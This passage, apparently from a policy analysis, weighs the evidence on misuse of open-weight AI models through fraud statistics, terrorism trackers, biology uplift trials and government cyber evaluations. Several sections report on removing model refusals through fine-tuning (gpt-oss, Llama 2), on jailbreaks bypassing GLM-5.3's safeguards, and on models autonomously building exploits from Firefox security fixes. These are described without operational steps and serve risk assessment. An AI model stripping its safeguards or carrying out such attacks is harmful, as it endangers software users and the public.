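The label means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. It covers cloned voices and fake videos as well as text, and could also cover a fake fund that promised victims an AI trading program. Yet *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) introduces the same figure as complaints about "AI-enabled fraud", which is a stronger claim than the FBI makes. The figure also misses cases in which AI was used, because many victims never learn that a machine wrote to them, as the FBI points out.

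Taken at face value, the labelled losses are too small to explain the recent rise. Without the $893 million, the total for 2025 would be $20.0 billion, still 20% more than in 2024. The label does not record which model a criminal used, so the share of these losses that involved open-weight models, if any, is unknown.

The effect of machine-written text should be easier to see in business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or an executive and asks a company to transfer money. Fluent, well-informed emails should help here more than almost anywhere else. Losses from this fraud rose about 11%, from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.0 billion in 2025, while total losses doubled. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. These figures are modest evidence against a large effect, though banks and companies may have become better at checking payments, which would hide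 some of it.

Whether phishing rose depends on the measure. Complaints about phishing and spoofing fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while the losses attached to them rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. Even after this elevenfold rise, phishing accounts for only 1% of all losses. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so an email that leads to a large fraudulent transfer may well be counted under another heading, and small changes in how analysts sort complaints could change the phishing figures substantially.

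The FBI's ransomware loss figures are close to useless as a measure of harm because they normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount at all. The reported losses were $59.6 million in 2023, $12.5 million in 2024 and $32.3 million in 2025. Ransom payments are easier to follow because criminals usually collect them in cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public. Chainalysis, a company that traces such transactions, put payments at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, a fall of about a third in the first full year after Llama 2's release. Its count misses payments to addresses that nobody has yet connected to a gang. Police raids and better backups could easily explain the fall, and they could also hide a rise caused by AI.

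The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, separately counts consumer fraud losses reported to it and its partners. These losses rose from $1.9 billion in 2019 to $8.8 billion in 2022 and $12.5 billion in 2024. Like the losses reported to the FBI, they grew faster before ChatGPT's release than after it. The two series are not independent, because the same victim can report to both agencies and investment scams now dominate both. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that the FTC counted $7.9 billion in investment scam losses in 2025, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion.

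### A before-and-after study

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025), which Hughes and colleagues mention briefly, is the most direct attempt to measure a change. It compared weekly reports from before and after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, in two datasets. One came from AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses that have attacked or spammed them. The other came from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

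Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the weeks before the release and another to the weeks after it:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*D* + β₃*P* + ε

Here *Y* is the number of reports in a week, *T* is the number of weeks since the start of the data, *D* is 0 before the release and 1 after it, *P* is the number of weeks since the release, and ε is the error. The coefficient β₂ measures any sudden jump, and β₃ measures any change in the trend.

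| | AbuseIPDB (addresses a week) | Chainabuse (reports a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before the release (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in the trend afterwards (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

The jumps are about 24% for AbuseIPDB and 76% for Chainabuse, relative to the level each trend had reached by then. Both are statistically significant, so something probably changed around the end of 2022.

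ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused the whole jump. For it to do so in the first week, criminals would have had to adopt it immediately and on a large scale. Gradual adoption should appear as a steeper trend, but reports to AbuseIPDB drifted slightly downwards after the release. Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more aware of AI scams, though many of these reports come from automatic security systems, which do not depend on awareness. This kind of regression can also show a rise over several months as a sudden jump, so the timing is not conclusive.

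The trend in reported cryptocurrency scams became steeper, but the change was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the price of bitcoin and the similarity between neighbouring weeks. The jump in reports remained significant, but its 95% confidence interval was 58 to 1,342 reports a week, so its size could be anywhere from negligible to large.

The Chainabuse data have a more serious problem, because the website was changing. Chainabuse launched in May 2022 (Circle, 2022), although the data go back to January 2021. An older site, BitcoinAbuse, had been collecting tens of thousands of reports a year. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) reports that BitcoinAbuse began sending its users to Chainabuse in June 2023, in the middle of the "after" period. In October 2023, TRM Labs (2023), the company behind Chainabuse, announced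 that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined all the old reports into one platform. Reports to Chainabuse would have risen in summer 2023 even if the number of scams had stayed the same.

The quality of these reports is also doubtful because BitcoinAbuse did not check submissions. Gomez and colleagues found that three of its six categories, including ransomware, were mostly spam such as advertisements.

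The Chainabuse totals also seem to contain a mistake, with about 118,000 reports apparently missing from the regression. When this kind of regression is fitted properly, its predictions add up to the number of reports used to fit it. The predictions from the Chainabuse coefficients add up to about 163,000 reports, but the paper gives a total of 281,115. The AbuseIPDB predictions match their total to within 2%.

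Other events happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, had gone bankrupt less than three weeks earlier, leaving many worried customers who were good targets for anyone offering to recover their money. Luu and Samuel say that a study like theirs would be stronger with a control series, meaning a comparable set of figures that ChatGPT should not have affected, but they did not use one. They also warn readers to be careful about inferring causes. Another easy test would be to repeat the analysis with a false release date, such as September 2022. If the jump were just as significant with that date, ChatGPT would be a poor explanation for it.

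Even with these corrections, the study would not be informative about open weights, because it compares the periods before and after the release of a closed model. GPT-J was already available in the "before" period, and LLaMA leaked three months into the "after" period.

### What fraudsters discuss

Sundriyal and colleagues studied online conversations to see where criminals use AI in fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine boards on Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web. They assigned the boards to six stages of fraud, from building tools to laundering the proceeds, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions.

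| Stage | Subject of the boards | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

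Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total, mentioned AI. Nearly all of them came after ChatGPT's release, when the rate rose from between one and two a month to 29. The hacking board accounted for 62% of the mentions. The two stages where criminals defraud banks and launder the proceeds had eight mentions in total. AI first came up on the banking board in May 2024 and on the laundering board in February 2025.

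The small size of those two boards only partly explains the low number of mentions. If their members had mentioned AI as often as members of the general fraud boards did, there would have been about 30.

Users of the hacking board discuss AI, while users of the other boards hardly do. This simpler description fits the figures from Sundriyal and colleagues better than their own, which is that fraudsters have adopted AI in the early stages of fraud but largely not in the later ones. The boards for forged documents belong to the later stages, yet users mentioned AI slightly more often there than on the general fraud boards and twice as often as on the boards for stolen cards.

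The study gives some evidence of interest in self-hosting. It lists search terms by frequency within each category, and both Llama and Ollama rank above Claude, though ChatGPT is far ahead with 375 matches. The list omits DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen, so the count misses posts that named only those models. The study therefore probably understates discussion of open models in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was new and many users of other forums were discussing it.

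People may also use AI without mentioning it. A launderer who has a chatbot translate a message has no reason to say so, and Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the lack of mentions reflects little use, slow adoption or the way people talk on such forums.

The boards also do little to explain the FBI's totals. They deal mainly with stolen cards, refunds, forged documents and bank accounts, while the largest losses come from investment scams run by organisations that do not need advice from Dread. Hughes and colleagues saw AI's main effects in social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams, which depend on producing a lot of text. The Dread study is good evidence that AI had not become a common topic among people who attack banks and launder money. It is much weaker evidence about scams that depend on long conversations with victims.

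### Terrorist plots and AI incident counts

Terrorism cases are fewer and easier to examine individually. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of real plots and attacks. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, according to a summary from Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. According to the summary, the tracker covers terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, so some of the killers may have had no political aim.

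The 70 deaths occurred in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI for some operational purpose. The total does not estimate how many of the victims would have survived if the attackers had not used AI. The tracker might include both an attacker who asked a chatbot about opening hours and one who asked it to correct a faulty bomb design, and every death in both attacks would count. One or two massacres could also account for most of the total.

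Tech Against Terrorism's headline figures do not separate open models from closed ones, so they do not show how many cases involved open weights. The number of tools is also of little help, because several products can run on the same model. Cases involving closed models are probably easier to find, because a provider may still have a record of the conversation after the attacker has destroyed his phone.

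The number of recorded terrorism cases involving AI appears to be rising, and *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes the increase as a surge. Some increase would have occurred even if chatbots were of no use to terrorists, because more people of every kind were using them. If four in ten young men use a chatbot each week, police should find one on the phones of about four in ten young male attackers, just as they find maps and a search engine. To show that AI had increased the danger, researchers would need to find that attackers who used it were more successful or more deadly than similar attackers who did not. There are only about 30 cases, most of them recent, so that comparison is barely possible.

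Individual cases could provide better evidence. If a plotter had failed for months with published instructions, then succeeded the day after a model found his mistake, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model made the attack possible. That conclusion would require his full chat history and a record of what else he read. In The Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a researcher at Moonshot, which works against violent extremism, asks whether AI gives people information they could not get otherwise. Other experts in the article point out that instructions for bombs and 3D-printed guns are already fairly easy to find online.

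Databases of AI incidents are even less suitable for counting harm. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), from July 2026, covers the activities of groups linked to ISIS and al-Qaeda in a single entry. According to its summary, which is labelled "AI generated", chatbots directly facilitated terrorism and deaths resulted. Several attacks can thus count as one incident, and the same database has an entry for the WormGPT variants, although the researcher who tested them had reported no victims. An annual count of such entries would be a more reliable measure of how often the subject was in the news than of how many people AI had harmed.

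In one report, the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremists online, said that an ISIS supporter claimed to be using an uncensored model. The claim is plausible because anyone can download such a model, but it does not establish what he ran or what he used it for. He may not have been using an open-weight model, because several of the "uncensored" chatbots sold to criminals in 2023 were closed OpenAI models under another name.

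## Biological and large-scale cyber misuse: what released models could do and what happened

No public report up to December 2026 seems to trace a catastrophe to an open-weight model. Tech Against Terrorism's count of deaths in attacks involving AI does not separate open models from closed ones. In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind. The theft killed nobody and did no lasting damage to an essential service, and nobody has confirmed that the thieves used an AI model of their own.

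Researchers have also tried to measure how close the released models came to making a catastrophe possible. In biology, the important test is whether a model helps a beginner more than a search engine would. In cybersecurity, researchers mostly measure how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself.

### The Llama 2 hackathon

The best-known early study is *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked hackathon participants to find out how to obtain and release a virus that had caused a past pandemic. Participants gave openly malicious requests to two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, one with its safeguards and one retrained to stop refusing. The version with safeguards usually refused, while the retrained version gave some participants nearly all the key information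 they would have needed to obtain the virus.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire such viruses, no matter how well developers had safeguarded the models. Their comparison supports the claim about safeguards. But no group of participants worked with the internet alone, so the study measured what people could learn from an uncensored model, not the uplift over what they could have found with a search engine in the same time. Knowing how to obtain a virus also doesn't give someone the skills to handle it in a laboratory.

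### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that included an internet-only group. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, in two groups of about 77, attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of a dangerous project. Four of those who could use language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%).

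Too few people finished the whole sequence for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion. Even if ten people in the model group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The individual tasks are more informative. The model group did better on four of the five, and the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot turned beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it is compatible with both no help at all and a doubling of the chance of success on a typical task.

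Models helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Together, the two results suggest that a lack of practical skill, more than a lack of information, limited the novices in the laboratory. People who already have that skill might gain more from a model, but neither study tested this.

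### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could and then tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests, which is of little use when anyone can remove the refusals. The tests assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

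The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

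The retrained model was generally the best of the open models, which included DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, but on most tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. On a new troubleshooting test, gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before the extra training. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology, which helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead.

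The researchers did not retrain the other open models for harm, so their comparison probably overstates how far ahead gpt-oss was. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. That version represented what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public one or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. If o3's safeguards actually stopped most people, an open model nearly as good as o3 gave those people capabilities they did not have before.

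Using o3 as the yardstick is also a problem because, by the time of the study, OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" biological capability, a level it had judged o3 to be below. OpenAI rates a model as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Open models were then only a few months behind closed ones in general ability. If biology followed the same pattern, open models reached ChatGPT Agent's level around the end of 2025, and a determined user could remove any safeguards they had.

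Later evidence fits that guess. In mid-2026 the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The result for gpt-oss is therefore a poor guide to the open models of 2026. There has not yet been a laboratory trial with models of that generation.

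To test gpt-oss's hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues trained it on puzzles from security competitions, but it still performed worse than o3. They wrote that the best models of the time were well below expert hackers and struggled to complete complex operations from start to finish. The month after gpt-oss came out, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign run largely through Claude. People still directed that campaign, so it does not refute their assessment, but the gap between models and experts was smaller than their description suggests.

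### How far behind the open models were

The strongest models have consistently been closed, so a company can restrict a dangerous ability, but only until an open model catches up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats this lag between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare.

| Estimate by | Ability | Period | Lag of open models |
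|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, uses different tests from AISI, so its October figure is not evidence that the gap had widened since the summer. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated networks, where a model has to sustain an attack over many steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also rated GLM-5.2 as equal in hacking ability to a closed model from February 2026.

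Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker might accept that because about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus 4.5.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated network

Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together. Their main exercise used a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone.

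UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have stopped at about step 15 on average. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

A second test covered 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any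 of this.

Completing one attack in ten is worrying if each attempt costs a few dozen dollars, because a criminal can try many networks and needs only some of the attacks to succeed. But the test network was easier to attack than most real targets. No one was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route through it existed. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. That would be enough for many ransomware attacks, but a power grid or a national payment system should be considerably harder to attack.

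Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement, presumably because much of hacking ability is general programming skill. Similarly, OpenAI roughly halved the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and the model did about as well on biology as a comparable one trained without that cut.

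### GLM-5.3 and the argument about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic restricted access because the model could build working attacks on software flaws without human help. Four months later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

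The two weeks seem to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had just spent months defending its decision to restrict a similar model. But they also cite an assessment by CAISI, which ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

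Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, saw the release as a test of the people who had raised the alarm in April. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a post in which he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after the release there was little public evidence of any great change. He also said that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

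It is uncertain whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from its August release gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos. Fasano and colleagues compare the two models mainly to point out that both can build complete exploits. GLM-5.3 may have had a weaker form of the same ability, in which case a quiet September is weaker evidence about Mythos than Lambert assumed.

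A bigger problem with his claim about April is that a leak then would have given attackers the model before defenders had found any flaws with it. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000. What happened in September is some evidence of what happens when such a model becomes public after defenders have had a head start, which Anthropic said it was trying to arrange.

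The head start may have been smaller than the number of discoveries suggests, because finding a flaw is quicker than fixing it. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to a November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine article. If most of those flaws were still unfixed in September and attackers made little use of them, that is some evidence for Lambert's view.

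How wrong the alarmists were also depends on what they predicted. Lambert quotes a strong prediction from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote only that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe" and gave no date, so one quiet month is weak evidence against its claim.

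### October 2026

A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people on social media called Black October. They included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He thought the damage so far had fallen mostly on companies that run large online services, but conceded that this could change.

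The wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence. When a researcher or a company reports a flaw, the software's maintainers can fix it, so a month of record disclosures may mean that defenders are working faster. Disclosures also give attackers a list of flaws in software that people have not yet updated. A disclosure does not show which model found the flaw. Closed models were better at finding flaws, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both running programmes to give defenders access to them.

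Security databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited has held steady, but the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The 2026 figure may rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit the recent flaws. These counts do not measure the number of victims, since attackers may use one flaw against three companies and another against 30,000. The figures fit Lambert's description of an acceleration fairly well, but they do not show how much of it came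 from open models.

### Attacking Firefox before the update arrives

In the same month, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a task that used to take an expert, turning Firefox's public security fixes into working attacks (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before it ships the new version to users. In between, an attacker can read the code, work out what was wrong and attack people who do not have the fix yet.

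Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which ones closed a security hole. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that it had a copy of the browser, a few simple tools and the public information available at the time. After one instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, the model worked without help. It built web pages that could read files, possibly including saved passwords, from the computer of anyone who opened them in Firefox. This worked against all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each.

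According to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), each attack also needed an unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox in which Firefox runs web pages, and the model rediscovered that flaw every time. Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release, after Epoch AI reported it. The six successes were less independent than they appear because they all relied on this flaw, but finding an unpublished flaw is harder than reading other people's fixes. The report also says that the same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts.

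This was a proof of concept, and Lambert is right that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, but that is not a great obstacle for criminals who already send millions of phishing links. For about six weeks, somebody with $1,000 and no special browser expertise could probably have built an attack on Firefox's 200 million users with a model that no company could switch off. It is unknown whether anybody did. Epoch AI addressed its advice to software makers, who can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

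### The Binance theft

Binance lost the $6.3 billion on 29 October, the day Epoch AI published its full report. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the thieves moved the money in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also holds responsible for a $1.5 billion theft in February 2025. North Korea denied the accusation.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's own account of the break-in. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews with an invented company, including a video call with its supposed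 chief executive. The coding test at the end contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they emptied the wallets with stolen credentials.

Security experts suspect, because the attack was so complex and precise, that the attackers also used AI to research their targets and deceive the engineers. Nobody has confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Skilled people working for five months could be that precise without AI, and North Korean hackers were already running fake job interviews in 2024.

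GLM-5.3 was probably not essential, because the first break-in came two months before its release. The group could have run GLM-5.3 or another open model on its own servers for the later stages without the FBI or Binance finding out. The only AI tool in Binance's account of the theft was Binance's own, and published information about the tool does not identify the model behind it.

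## What the absence of catastrophe shows about open and closed models

In 2024, capable open-weight models had been available for about a year, and there was no catastrophe to study. Researchers and the US government both tried to work out how dangerous such releases were by looking at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what was already possible.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and Bommasani divide the analysis of a threat into six steps, which they adapted from computer security. One threat they analyze is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search other software for flaws.

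1. Describe the threat. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or teams backed by a state.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
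4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one. A closed provider can watch its users, but honest security staff also search for flaws, so it might not recognise the abuse.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer, and defenders usually have better access to the systems they protect.
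6. State the assumptions. Here they are that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models will not tip the balance towards attackers.

The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and there were already known victims. So the method does not always produce results that favor open models, even though the 25 researchers included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host such models.

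The sixth step matters most for anyone using the result today, because a conclusion of low risk in February 2024 depended on assumptions about later models and needs rechecking whenever those models change. In 2026, defenders did get the best hacking models first, but they had fixed only a small part of the flaws they found when open models began to catch up.

Kapoor and Bommasani also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, including the Llama 2 hackathon, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right. By itself, though, it cannot show either that open models increased the risk or that they did not. They also acknowledged that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

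### The US government's answer

In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. People who cite the report as official proof that open models are safe leave out the second finding.

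NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with search engines or smaller models, and greater with future releases than with the open weights already available. Evidence on all three comparisons is scarce because researchers mostly test models that developers have already released. NTIA recognised that evidence good enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive too late to prevent its release.

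NTIA proposed that the government monitor open models by collecting evidence through research and audits, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and acting if a model crosses them, possibly by restricting access. NTIA particularly wanted to know how long open models take to match the best closed ones, since closed models can give early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. The British and American institutes produced this kind of evidence when they tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in 2026.

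The NTIA report's scope was narrower than its title suggests, because a presidential order had asked the agency about models with at least tens of billions of parameters. That excludes GPT-J, Mistral 7B and the eight-billion-parameter Llama models that the CopyCop network and the Qianyue surveillance tool apparently used. Much of the documented misuse of self-hosted models up to 2025 therefore involved models too small for the report to cover.

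NTIA also wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

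The 2026 report is the closest there is to an official international view. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers. It makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Despite further research, Casper and colleagues still called it unclear in August 2026 how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

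### A baseline that rises with every release

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that governments should judge openness by its marginal risk. Both it and the 2026 edition warned that many small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

Suppose a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk from models already in circulation, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds the full 10%, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times what it was at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such a baseline could let risk grow exponentially. It argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw those. Later that year, OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss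 partly on a comparison with other companies' open models.

The essay *marginal risk is bs* also makes the moral objection that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. It adds that a developer whose next model would fail a marginal-risk test can pass by taking several smaller steps.

A commenter disputed the essay's arithmetic with an example of three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to control it. The total chance of disaster is about 89%, but without any one of the developers it would still be about 86%. The commenter was correcting an estimate, but the example supports the essay's main complaint, because each developer could truthfully say that it was adding less than three percentage points to the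 risk of a disaster that was already very likely.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a model to the technology of a past year, such as 2023, and comparing it to a baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers use the two inconsistently. The tenth release in the regulator's example would clearly fail if measured against the original baseline.

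Open releases can also affect how companies protect closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI judged the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk and remained more protective than the other developer. An open model whose users can remove its safeguards is an obvious candidate for such a release. The policies permit these adjustments and are not evidence that any company has made them, but they mean that the risks from open and closed models are not independent.

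Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk would stay the same if companies did this. Some harms grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone.

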